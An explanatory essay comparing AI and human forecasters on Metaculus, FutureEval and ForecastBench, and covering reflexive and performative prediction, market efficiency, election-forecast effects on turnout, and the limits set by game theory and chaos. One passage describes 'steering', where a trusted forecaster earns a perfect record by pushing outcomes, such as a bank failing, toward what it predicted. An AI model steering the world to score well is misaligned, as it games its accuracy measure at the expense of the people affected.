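The Metaculus Cup is an open contest in which people and AI bots answer about 50 or 60 topical questions each season. An AI won it for the first time this September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that Metaculus forecasters had put the chance of a bot winning the summer Cup at 15%. The best bot had come eighth a year earlier.

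Winning the Cup takes luck as well as skill. Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025) reports that when that bot came eighth, the Metaculus engineer Ben Wilson warned that the contest had only 60 questions and that most entrants were amateurs. Many entrants also answer few questions. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants in the spring 2026 Cup, in the top 3%, but it was also 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

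Metaculus runs a stricter test called FutureEval. In spring 2026, Metaculus had 173 bots answer 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the organisers hid their forecasts from the bots. The organisers picked the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, so luck on the shared questions could not help a bot get into the team. They then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes/no questions, and compared the two teams. For a yes/no question, the bot team's score is:

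100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened ÷ professionals' probability for what happened)

A score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did, for example 49% instead of 60%. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the scores up to the spring, and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, adds the latest season:

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
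|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The professionals' summer lead of 0.26 points is tiny, like giving a 60% chance to something that happens when the bots give it 59.8%. The last interval in the table follows from Wilson's reported p-value of 0.935. The bots have clearly improved since mid-2025, but the test is too imprecise to exclude a real lead of several points for either side.

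Nine of the ten individual professionals still beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. The choice of bots also matters, since a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.

The autumn Cup should provide newer evidence when it ends on 1 January 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute also planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

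### Is the comparison fair?

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that ForecastBench compares today's AI with the superforecasters of 2024. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line* that 39 superforecasters made their predictions on 21 July 2024, and that 57 of their market questions have since been resolved. The AI systems answered later questions, which may have been easier or harder.

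The institute adjusts for this by comparing each forecast on a market question with the market price on the day the forecast was due. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 on their questions and the market had 0.100, so they beat it by 0.017. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.022 on its own questions. This adjustment would favour one side if that side had more of the kinds of question on which markets are easier to beat. Dominus estimated that the different mix of questions changed the superforecasters' lead over the market by less than 0.001. The small number of questions is a bigger problem, because the superforecasters' true lead could plausibly be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.035.

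Good Judgment also objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. This probably lowered their accuracy, since teamwork helped a lot in the intelligence agencies' tournament. But the human score on ForecastBench comes from the median of all the superforecasters' predictions, which already removes much of the noise in individual forecasts.

The objection about the old baseline mostly doesn't apply to FutureEval, because people and bots forecast the same questions in the same season. Good Judgment cites Metaculus's statement that its professionals had beaten the bots "by a large margin". That was true in the first half of 2025, but not in either season of 2026.

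Another problem is that an AI could do well on ForecastBench by copying market prices, because the benchmark shows forecasters the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due. Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received. Dominus found that the institute's own test models scored 51.5 on market questions without the price, barely better than always answering 50%. With the price they scored 68.1, but they would have scored 70.9 by submitting it unchanged. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price, and none was significantly more accurate after Dominus allowed for the number of tests.

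The superforecasters also saw the market prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right, so the comparison is fair in this respect. But it measures what each side can add to a price that other forecasters have already produced, so it does not show that AI would match people on a question that no market covers. The dataset questions avoid this problem, but they favour AI because they reward looking up a lot of data and working out base rates.

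Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system predicted US interest-rate decisions as well as the market but no better. The system's written reasoning showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market put it in the low 90s. A single correct forecast of 100% is weak evidence of better judgement, since someone who is always overconfident would also have made it.

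AI forecasters that match humans on ordinary questions may still do worse on conditional ones, such as how a party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the institute tested this about a year earlier and found AI significantly worse on conditional questions. The experts he spoke to think AI is still behind top superforecasters on these questions but expect it to improve gradually. The institute is preparing a new benchmark.

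Decision-makers usually want to know what a policy would cause. Predictions of this kind are even harder to test, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the policy. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on many times. Like the separate worlds of the Music Lab experiment, these repeated games let researchers observe the range of possible results, though only for a game.

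### Has anyone's prediction failed?

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)" (quoted in Astral Codex Ten). They thought this especially likely if AI is compared with "teams of humans", and more so if those teams are "augmented with simple automated tools". They reasoned that such events have a high irreducible error and that human performance is "essentially near that limit".

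Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI not to get far ahead of trained people, and so far it has not. But parity does not confirm their reason, since an AI that is still improving would also match people at some point. The current tests are also only partly about geopolitics. FutureEval includes questions on sport, technology and companies, and Good Judgment notes that ForecastBench has asked whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup.

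The wording could lead to disputes about whether the prediction came true. Narayanan and Kapoor do not say how large a lead would be "meaningful", and "simple automated tools" is becoming hard to apply. de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, writes that top human forecasters already use AI for research and analysis. If their tools may include an AI forecaster, people can always match it by copying its answer, so the prediction can hardly fail.

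In *AI and Its Consequences*, other forecasters publicly bet against the prediction, giving a 60% chance that AI would meaningfully outperform most trained people working without AI at geopolitical forecasting by the end of November 2026. That date has passed without a clear result. The best bot in the summer FutureEval test finished ahead of six of the ten professionals, but the bots as a team had no lead.

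### How much room is left above the best people?

Daniel Reeves, who studied prediction markets at Yahoo, thinks little room for improvement is left. He bases this on *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010), which compared prediction markets with polls and simple statistical models on more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and about 100 films.

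Betting markets should be hard to beat, because anyone who knows better can make money by correcting the price. For football, Goel and colleagues compared them with a model that used only home advantage and the two teams' recent records. If team A plays at home against team B, the model gives A this chance of winning:

0.58 + (A's share of wins − B's share of wins) ÷ 2

The figure of 0.58 is how often home teams win, and the shares cover each team's last 16 games. Goel and colleagues also turned these probabilities into forecasts of the winning margin. The last column shows how much of the squared error each method removes, compared with using home advantage alone:

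| Forecast of the winning margin | Typical error, in points | Squared error removed |
|---|---|---|
| Home advantage only | 14.5 | 0% |
| Home advantage and recent records | 13.7 | 11% |
| Average forecast in an online contest | 13.4 | 15% |
| Betting markets | 13.3 | 16% |

The markets' typical error was only 3% smaller than the simple model's. In predicting films' opening weekends, the markets did about 6% better than a model using the number of cinema screens and the volume of Google searches. Goel and colleagues concluded that additional information soon stops helping much, and that there may be "rather severe limits to prediction".

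In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander replies that the same gains can look large. Knowing both teams' records cuts the typical error by 0.8 points, and using the market cuts it by another 0.4, so the market adds half as much as knowing which teams are playing and how good they are. Both descriptions are accurate, because most of the error remains with either method, but the market's gain is large compared with the simple model's.

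Alexander also argues that sport is a poor guide to politics because its organisers use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched and games uncertain. Few people would watch a game with an obvious winner. Goel and colleagues had anticipated this objection and looked separately at games between winning and losing teams. The Las Vegas market's typical error in those games was still only slightly smaller than the simple model's (13.2 points against 13.5). Baseball had no strict salary cap, yet its games were even harder to predict, and the market did no better than the model. So uneven teams do not give markets a large advantage over simple models, but this is only weak evidence about events outside sport.

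Alexander compares Brier scores to argue that politics is more predictable than sport. Markets on sport beat a constant forecast of 50% by about 0.04, while Metaculus's professionals beat it by 0.13 on mostly geopolitical questions. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Home teams win 58% of football games, so 50% is close to the best constant forecast. Many political questions, however, ask about changes that usually do not happen. If only a fifth of the questions end in "yes", as in the intelligence agencies' tournament, always saying 20% beats always saying 50% by 0.09, and the professionals beat always saying 20% by only 0.04.

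Politics may be more predictable than sport without leaving the best human forecasters more room to improve, because they may already have found most of what makes it predictable. The football study is also weak evidence for a ceiling. Goel and colleagues found that adding team identities to the market's forecast did not improve it, so the market was not missing anything obvious, but they could not test how well a forecaster with every player's medical records would have done.

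A system built at the investment firm Bridgewater provides more direct evidence that markets fall short of the ceiling. According to *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level*, the system was less accurate than the prices on busy prediction markets, but a combination of its forecasts and the prices was more accurate than the prices alone. The system's forecasts must therefore have contained information that the prices did not reflect.

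### Alexander's three anchors

Alexander puts the odds at about 70 to 30 that AI will far surpass top human forecasters rather than level off near them. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Reeves says he trusts extrapolations of past progress too readily.

To estimate how far AI might go, Alexander uses a scale based on Metaculus scores. An older model, GPT-4, is at 0, professional forecasters are at about 35 and a perfect score is about 100. Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally successful forecasters, is somewhere between 40 and 50. He then considers three "anchors", each of which assumes that AI's eventual lead over the best people will be as large as some other known gap:

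- the lead of prediction markets over simple models in the 2010 study
- the lead of Samotsvety over ordinary professional forecasters
- the distance between top human chess players and perfect play, which he takes to be worth about three pawns.

To make the results concrete, he imagines a market that stands at 50% on an event that will in fact happen, and estimates what probability the AI would give on average. These averages look small partly because they include questions on which the AI leans the wrong way. The last two columns translate them into a well-calibrated forecaster who splits such questions into a likelier half and a less likely half:

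| Anchor | Score | Average probability for an event that will happen | Forecasts for the two halves | Brier score (market: 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markets over simple models | 56 | 54% | 64% and 36% | 0.23 |
| Samotsvety over professionals | 65 | 56% | 67% and 33% | 0.22 |
| Perfect chess over top players | 85 | 62% | 74% and 26% | 0.19 |

Even a forecaster at the chess anchor would have about three-quarters of the market's squared error on these questions. An AI could therefore be far ahead of people on Alexander's scale and still be unsure about most close calls.

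The anchors are very rough, as Alexander acknowledges. He converted some scores between scales using back-of-the-envelope arithmetic that relied on AI. The 50 for Samotsvety comes from its own track record page, which he describes as something of an advertisement, and a reviewer suggested that 40 was more realistic. Samotsvety's lead over the professionals is 15 points if it scores 50, but only 5 if it scores 40. Adding the same lead to Samotsvety's score gives 65 or 45, and adding three times the lead, as in the chess anchor, gives 95 or 55.

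A deeper problem with the chess anchor is that chess involves no chance and hides nothing from the players, so the whole gap between a grandmaster and perfect play comes from errors in thinking. In forecasting, much of the gap to a perfect score may come from chance or from facts that nobody can obtain. Alexander argues that chess can still show how close top people come to the best possible thinking. That may be so, but chess cannot show how much of forecasters' remaining error comes from poor thinking, which determines how much their forecasts could improve through better thinking.

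None of the anchors uses data on how much chance there is in politics. The model that Satopää and colleagues fitted to data from the intelligence agencies' tournament is a better guide to one part of the question. It implies that an AI that reasoned perfectly but knew only what superforecasters knew would have a Brier score only about a fifth lower than theirs. A larger gain would have to come from finding more information.

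AI may have an advantage in research. De Neufville writes that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. These facts were public, but few forecasters would have had the time or the languages to find them. He also lists weaknesses that developers could probably fix, such as being unable to read some web pages, and concludes that AI systems are not close to their ceiling.

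People and AI also share errors that look correctable. According to Alexander, the best forecasters of both kinds underestimate AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, within the year, and AI then solved one. One miss could be bad luck, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest that forecasters are misusing information they already have. On this subject, at least, neither people nor AI can have reached the ceiling.

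### How a plateau would look in the data

Alexander estimated that in July 2026 the best AI forecasters scored about 31 on the Metaculus scale and the professionals about 36, and that AI was gaining 0.9 points a month. If that continues, the best systems will reach about 42 by July 2027 and 53 by July 2028, which would put them above even the generous estimate for Samotsvety. If people are already near the limit, the scores should flatten out in the high 30s or 40s, even as the underlying models keep improving at other things. Alexander expects a good indication within a year and a decisive answer within two.

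FutureEval could also show the difference, but only with more data. On questions with even odds, the forecasters in the table of anchors would beat a forecast of 50% by about 4, 6 and 12 points on FutureEval's scale. The standard error was about 2 points in the spring and 3 in the summer, so a single season would clearly show a lead of 12 points but could easily miss a lead of 4. Organisers would need to combine several seasons to detect the smaller lead. The change from −1.25 to −0.26 between spring and summer is far too small to be evidence for either view.

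If averaging the two teams' forecasts clearly beat both, neither could have reached the limit. The spread of the spring scores implies that the probabilities the bots and professionals gave to the actual outcome typically differed by about a fifth, as 60% and 50% do. Averaging two such forecasts improves the score by only about 0.4 points, so the two teams seem to have used much the same information in much the same way. We would expect that near a ceiling, but also if the bots were relying on the same news and base rates as the professionals.

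The gap between professional forecasters and AI could stay near zero while both become more accurate, if the professionals use better AI tools each year. Comparing new systems with market prices could also hide improvement, because bots now trade on those markets and may make the prices more accurate. To measure improvement, it would help to keep running an old system with the same instructions on each new set of questions and compare newer systems with it. Metaculus already runs its own bots with a nearly constant prompt, though an old model gradually becomes easier to beat as its background knowledge goes out of date.

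AI may also level off on some kinds of questions before others. In the spring, the bot team beat the professionals by 3.5 points on numerical questions and lost by 2.5 on yes/no questions, although the samples were small. Alexander's impression is that bots are slightly better in finance and people slightly better elsewhere. AI's average score across all subjects could therefore keep rising after it had stopped improving at predicting elections and wars, the events Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind.

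Reeves and Alexander also disagree about what a plateau would mean. Alexander thinks that if AI plateaus at the human level in forecasting, it might do the same in persuasion or research. Reeves replies that this gives Narayanan and Kapoor too much credit. His objection is reasonable, because a plateau caused by chance in world events would not show that AI had stopped getting better at thinking, or that it would stall at tasks where chance matters less.

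## What happens when a forecast changes what it forecasts?

Most of the forecasts in the tournaments and AI benchmarks were scored without anyone acting on them. If governments, investors or voters trusted a forecaster, they might respond to a forecast in ways that changed the outcome, making it harder to predict. Philosophers call a prediction reflexive if its publication or use changes the outcome it predicts.

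The best-known kind of forecast that changes its own outcome is the self-fulfilling prophecy. The sociologist Merton (1948) coined the term in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* for an initially false belief that leads people to behave in ways that make it true. In his example, set in 1932, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail, and the bank fails because depositors rush to withdraw their money. He called the opposite a "suicidal prophecy", now usually known as a self-defeating one. A common example is a traffic app predicting that a road will be clear, which leads drivers to switch to it and jam it. Merton thought forecasts could change outcomes only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit.

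Reflexive predictions make a forecaster's record harder to interpret. Merton pointed out that the person who started the rumour can cite the bank's collapse as proof that they were right. A correct warning will look like a mistake if people heed it and prevent the disaster.

### When a published forecast can still come true

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would cause economic activity that invalidated it (recounted in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction*, 2023). Two papers answered him in 1954, one by Herbert Simon on elections and the other, Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events*, mainly on prices. Both showed that a forecaster can sometimes allow for the public's reaction and publish a number that is still right.

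If a forecaster publishes p, the outcome that follows is R(p), with both on a scale from 0 to 1. The forecast comes true if R(p) = p. At p = 0 the outcome cannot be lower than the forecast, and at p = 1 it cannot be higher. So if R has no sudden jumps, there must be at least one forecast that comes true when published.

Suppose that some voters like to back a winner, so that a candidate's share of the vote is 0.40 plus 0.3 times the share that voters expect. Without a forecast, everyone expects a tie, and the candidate gets 55%. A pollster who works this out and publishes 55% will be wrong, because the candidate then gets 56.5%. The forecast that comes true is the solution of:

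p = 0.40 + 0.3p

which is 0.40 ÷ 0.7, or 57.1%.

The proof shows that such a number exists but not how to find it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that the forecaster would need to know the whole function R, including how many people will believe the forecast. If half the voters ignore it and still expect a tie, the right number is 55.9% instead of 57.1%.

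In this example, though, ignoring the public's reaction completely leads to an error of only 1.5 percentage points, well within the usual error of election polls. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in social prediction is making a correct private forecast, one that nobody else sees. That seems right when people respond weakly and smoothly, because the missing facts and later accidents that spoil private forecasts are then a much bigger problem than the public's reaction.

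When people strongly imitate one another, any of several forecasts can come true. If everyone trusts a bank regulator, a forecast that depositors will panic can start a run, and a forecast that they will stay calm can prevent one. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", and people who do the opposite, such as drivers avoiding traffic, "hermits". In his model, a trusted forecaster can make a correct public forecast about a group of trackers even if no correct private forecast was possible, because publishing the forecast determines what they will do. The difficulty is getting people to believe the forecast. In a group with many hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is.

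### When no published number is right

The 1954 argument fails if the response to a forecast jumps at some threshold. Suppose the risk of a financial crisis is 80% unless the government takes emergency measures, which would cut it to 10%. The government takes them only if a respected institute puts the risk at 50% or more. The institute then cannot publish an accurate figure, because any forecast of 50% or more lowers the risk to 10%, and any lower forecast leaves it at 80%.

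Jumps of this kind are plausible in politics, where laws and officials often use thresholds. A correct forecast may also fail to exist for subtler reasons. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) extended Grunberg and Modigliani's question from a single market to a general model of exchange under uncertainty. Jordan found that even an otherwise well-behaved economy may have no statistically correct public prediction, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

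The institute could avoid the problem by publishing two numbers, 80% if the government does nothing and 10% if it acts. Both are correct, and the government can use them to decide whether to act. But as with other conditional forecasts, nobody can check more than one of them.

Keeping the forecast secret also works, but only until someone uses it. If an intelligence agency privately puts the risk at 80%, that estimate is right as long as the agency does nothing. Once it warns a minister who can order the emergency measures, the risk falls to 10%. The size of this effect depends on how much power the user has over the outcome. A tourist who cancels a trip because of the forecast has no effect on the crisis.

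Forecasters who face many similar cases have another option, which is to choose their forecasts partly at random. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that they can then always learn to produce calibrated forecasts, however abruptly people respond. In the crisis example, the institute could publish 50% in three cases out of seven and 49.9% in the other four. The average risk is then (3 × 10% + 4 × 80%) ÷ 7 = 50%, so crises happen about as often as the institute's forecasts imply.

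This is a poor kind of success, because crises follow 10% of the 50% forecasts and 80% of the 49.9% forecasts. The algorithms in Perdomo's examples are designed to pass tests that vary smoothly with the published number, and such tests cannot distinguish two figures so close together. The forecasts also have a Brier score of about 0.25 and an R-squared of about zero, because they are nearly the same in every case. Perdomo shows more generally that forecasts can be calibrated and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

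An outsider who saw the institute's published number and kept their own forecast private could forecast 10% or 80%, depending on that number, and average a Brier score of 0.13. The information needed for a much better forecast therefore exists, but the institute cannot publish that forecast as a single number without making it false.

### Learning the reaction from repeated forecasts

Computer scientists have returned to the problem because companies now use predictions to decide what millions of people see or whether they get a loan. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Companies usually deal with the resulting changes by retraining, which means repeatedly collecting new outcomes and refitting the model.

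In the election example, retraining would mean publishing each result as the next forecast. A forecast of 50% leads to a result of 55%, a forecast of 55% to 56.5%, and a forecast of 56.5% to 56.95%. The forecasts approach 57.1%, with each error 0.3 times the previous one. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges in this way if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the measure of error meets certain conditions. They call the end point performatively stable, meaning that the model is the best one for the data its own use produces.

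When people respond more strongly to a forecast, retraining can make forecasts worse. Suppose that when an app forecasts that a share p of drivers will take a bridge, the share who take it is 1.1 − 1.2p. A forecast of 50% would come true. But if the app starts with 55%, only 44% take the bridge. If it then forecasts 44%, the share rises to 57%, and after a forecast of 57% it falls to 41%. Each error is 20% larger than the last.

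*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows how to find the right forecast anyway, assuming that the outcome is the sum of a stable part, such as the quality of a video, and a part proportional to the forecast. Both the election and the bridge fit this assumption. Two rounds of retraining are then enough to work out both parts. When the app lowered its forecast by 11 points, from 55% to 44%, the share of drivers taking the bridge rose by 13.2 points, from 44% to 57.2%. The share therefore falls by 13.2 ÷ 11 = 1.2 points for each point the forecast rises. The stable part is 0.44 + 1.2 × 0.55 = 1.1, and the forecast that comes true is 1.1 ÷ (1 + 1.2) = 50%.

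Hardt also shows that shrinking every forecast towards zero can make retraining settle when the response is strong, but this alone doesn't make the forecasts correct. If the app divides each new forecast by 1.5, it settles on 41% while 61% of drivers take the bridge. The app would still need the algebra to get to 50%.

These methods depend on repetition. An app can try a different forecast every morning, and drivers will probably respond tomorrow much as they did today. Hardt shows that if the response changes over time, two rounds are no longer enough to infer it without further assumptions. Nobody can rerun a presidential election with a different forecast, so a forecaster would have to estimate the public's reaction from other elections or from experiments.

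A stable forecast may also be far from the most accurate one. Suppose a bank fails with whatever probability a trusted analyst publishes. A forecast of 50% is then perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.25, while forecasts of 0% and 100% always come true and have a perfect score of 0. An analyst paid only for accuracy would do equally well by saving the bank or ruining it. A perfect forecasting record could come from predicting the world as it is, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or from pushing the world towards outcomes that are easier to predict, which they call steering.

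### Why profitable patterns fade

In financial markets, a forecast can fail because people believe it. Suppose an analyst discovers that shares in small companies have risen 5% every January, and publishes the finding. Readers buy the shares in December to profit from the rise. Their buying pushes up the December price, so less of the increase is left for January. If enough of them buy, the pattern disappears, even though the analyst was right about the past.

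Errors in market prices should not disappear completely, for a reason the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz explained in 1980. If prices already reflected everything that anyone could find out, investors could not earn back the cost of research. They would stop doing it, and prices would then no longer reflect the information. A market can therefore settle only where the errors are large enough for investors to recover the cost of the research that keeps prices nearly accurate. If research becomes cheaper, for example because AI does it, the remaining errors should shrink.

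David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff measured how much predictability remains after academics publish a way to predict share returns. According to Fortune (2012), an early version of their study covered 82 characteristics used for such predictions. McLean explained that investors learn from the papers and trade on them, which brings prices closer to the shares' underlying value and makes the strategies less profitable.

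The final version appeared in 2016 and covered 97 predictors. Returns were 26% lower in the period after the original data ended but before publication, and 58% lower after publication. A strategy that had earned 1% a month in the original data would have earned 0.74% and then 0.42%. Readers of the published paper cannot have caused the first drop. It probably arose mostly because researchers tend to publish patterns that luck exaggerated in their data. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further drop of 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the pattern. Returns fell less for shares that were costly or risky to trade, as one would expect if traders remove a pattern only when the profit justifies the cost and risk.

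Unpredictable share prices are weak evidence that the economy is unpredictable. If investors get better at predicting company profits, share prices will reflect those profits earlier. This makes profits easier to predict from share prices, but the next price change will be at least as hard to predict as before.

Prediction markets can also give people a reason to change the event being predicted. In October 2025, traders on Kalshi and Polymarket bet on which words Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, would use in its quarterly call with investors. At the end of the call, its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said he had been following the market and read out the remaining words. The stakes were small and he was joking, but someone watching the odds had full control of the outcome. Such a market is reliable only as long as that person doesn't care about the bets. An inflation figure or a national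 election is much harder for one person to change.

### Do election forecasts keep voters at home?

Simon's paper was about two reactions to polls. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues describe these as the bandwagon effect, a shift towards leading parties, and the underdog effect, a shift towards trailing ones. They note that researchers disagree about how strong the effects are. A forecast might also discourage people from voting if they come to believe the result is already decided.

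Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, tested this with two experiments. In the first, 4,151 Americans read about an imaginary Senate race. Some of them saw a candidate's projected share of the vote, some saw the equivalent probability of winning, and some saw both. With the polling error that the researchers assumed, 55% of the vote was equivalent to an 87% chance of winning. The average answers were:

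| | Saw "55% of the vote" | Saw "87% chance of winning" |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of the vote | 56.5% | 64.6% |
| Expected chance of winning | 59.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the probability expected a landslide, and about 9% of those who saw only the probability seem to have mistaken it for a vote share. Yet people who saw the probability also thought the candidate less likely to win than the forecast implied, which may be why the election forecaster Nate Silver objected that the experiment had found underconfidence. The two results are compatible because the experiment measured the vote share people expected separately from the chance of winning they perceived.

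The second experiment was a game in which 1,171 people each played five rounds. Players received $15 and joined one of two teams. In each round they could pay $1 to vote for their team, and they believed that voting would raise its chance of winning. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding, they saw a projected vote share and a probability of winning, both chosen at random. When the probability was 20 points away from even odds, voting fell by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1), and at 40 points away it fell by 6.9. The projected vote share had no detectable effect, but it varied only between 40% and 60%, which made an effect harder to detect.

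Real voters may behave differently, since many vote out of duty or habit and hear about the election from many sources. Gelman (2020), in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*, reviews the dispute that followed. The psychologists Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen also found that people misread probability forecasts, but found no significant effect on intentions to vote, even after pooling four studies with 854 people (p = 0.13). Gelman considers their estimate too noisy to settle the question. The first experiment by Westwood and colleagues was also unlikely to detect such an effect, because 93% of participants said they would vote.

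Studies of actual turnout are also mixed. Westwood and colleagues cite research on French overseas territories that used to vote after the mainland's exit polls had come out, which estimated that this lowered turnout by 12 percentage points. This is probably close to the largest effect one could expect, because exit polls leave much less doubt about the result than a forecast made weeks earlier. Telling Americans by phone that a race was close raised turnout among those reached. But postcards had no effect in studies including *One in a Million* (Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues, 2017), though nobody can tell how many recipients read them.

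Lower turnout changes the result only if one side loses more votes than the other. In the game, Westwood and colleagues found no evidence that players on the leading team reacted differently from players on the trailing one. They suspect that Democrats were more affected in 2016 because the websites that published probabilities had mostly left-leaning audiences.

Suppose a candidate leads 52% to 48%, 60% of each side would normally vote, and a forecast gives the leader a 90% chance. Suppose a third of the leader's supporters and a sixth of the opponent's follow the forecast, and that it lowers turnout among those who follow it by 6.9 points, as in the game. The lead then shrinks from 4 points to about 3. A change of that size is enough to reverse a very close election, but here the favourite still wins. Urminsky makes the related point that the misreading is greatest when one side is far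 ahead, when a few missing votes matter least.

Forecasts have a clearer effect on markets. On the night of the 2018 congressional elections, the website FiveThirtyEight misread partial counts and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. Westwood and colleagues report that the Republicans' odds on the betting site PredictIt then rose above 50%, and that yields on US government bonds jumped by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Financial experts blamed the forecast because little else was happening. An outsider could have mistaken trades based on the faulty model for independent confirmation of it.

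### Opponents who gain from being unpredictable

A general hiding the location of an attack cares about being predicted by a forecaster, while voters and drivers usually don't. The simplest model of this kind of conflict is matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails at the same time. Player A wins a dollar if the coins match, and player B wins a dollar if they differ.

If A plays heads 60% of the time, B can win 60% of the games by always playing tails. A's best defence is to choose at random, playing each side half the time, for example by tossing the coin. B then wins half the games whatever B does. Extra intelligence doesn't help, as long as B cannot see the coin or predict the toss. But people are bad at inventing random sequences. In the 1950s, the mathematician Claude Shannon built a simple machine that usually beat human players by finding patterns in their choices.

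When both players know the stakes, B can at least predict A's strategy, which is to play heads with 50% probability. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, proved that even this prediction can be impossible if the players don't know how much their opponent values each outcome. In their example, the players win ice cream, milkshakes, cola or crisps instead of dollars, and neither knows the other's tastes.

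A perfectly rational player randomises only if both choices are worth exactly the same to her. Suppose that B, judging from past games, thinks A will play heads with a probability of 12.7%. She would be indifferent only if her preferences happened to balance exactly at that number, which has probability zero, so she will definitely play one side. If A predicts this correctly, he will play the side that beats her. But if B predicts that, she will switch and A's prediction will be wrong, so at least one of them must be predicting badly.

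That version assumes that the players care only about the current game. Foster and Young extend the result to players who plan ahead, under these assumptions:

- Two players repeat a game in which one's gain is roughly the other's loss, and in which every equilibrium requires both to randomise over all their options.
- Chance alters each player's payoffs slightly, once, before play begins, and only that player knows the result.
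- Both players are perfectly rational, and value later rewards less than immediate ones.
- They learn about each other only by observing past moves.

Whatever learning method the players use, with probability one at least one of them then never learns to predict the other, meaning that the average squared error in the predicted probabilities never shrinks to zero. According to an early manuscript, bad predictions occur in almost every period, but the claim in the published abstract is weaker, that they occur "a positive fraction of the time".

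The theorem is a rare example of a limit that better reasoning cannot remove, but it covers less than its title suggests. The last assumption excludes spies, intercepted messages and, if the opponent is a computer program, a copy of its code, any of which could reveal the opponent's payoffs or next move. The proof also assumes that both players are perfectly rational, so it does not rule out a very capable player predicting an ordinary person.

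Foster and Young add that an outside observer may still find regularities in the players' average behaviour. Under one simple learning rule, for example, the long-run share of heads approaches its equilibrium value even though the players never learn to predict each other. Similarly, a historian might be able to estimate how often armies attack the weakest point of a front but not predict where the next attack will come.

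Being predictable is also useful in many political relationships. A country that wants to deter an invasion has to convince its enemies that it will fight back, and a government that wants allies has to convince them that it will keep its promises. Even when unpredictability helps, it can be hard to maintain. A general who chooses a landing beach by tossing a coin must still move ships and troops towards it, and an enemy may be able to see them. Randomising protects a decision best while it is still easy to change and nobody has begun to carry it out.

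## Do chaos and information theory set limits for any intelligence?

Foster and Young's theorem applies only when two players are trying to outguess each other, but chaos could limit forecasters even when nobody is reacting to them. In the technical sense, a system is chaotic if it follows fixed rules and stays within bounds, but two almost identical starting states move apart exponentially fast. Even a forecaster who knows the rules perfectly will eventually go wrong, because no measurement of the starting state is exact.

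### How errors grow

If errors double every τ days, an initial error e becomes e × 2^(t/τ) after t days. The forecast is useful until the error reaches the largest tolerable size, E. Solving for that time gives the forecast horizon:

horizon = τ × log₂(E ÷ e)

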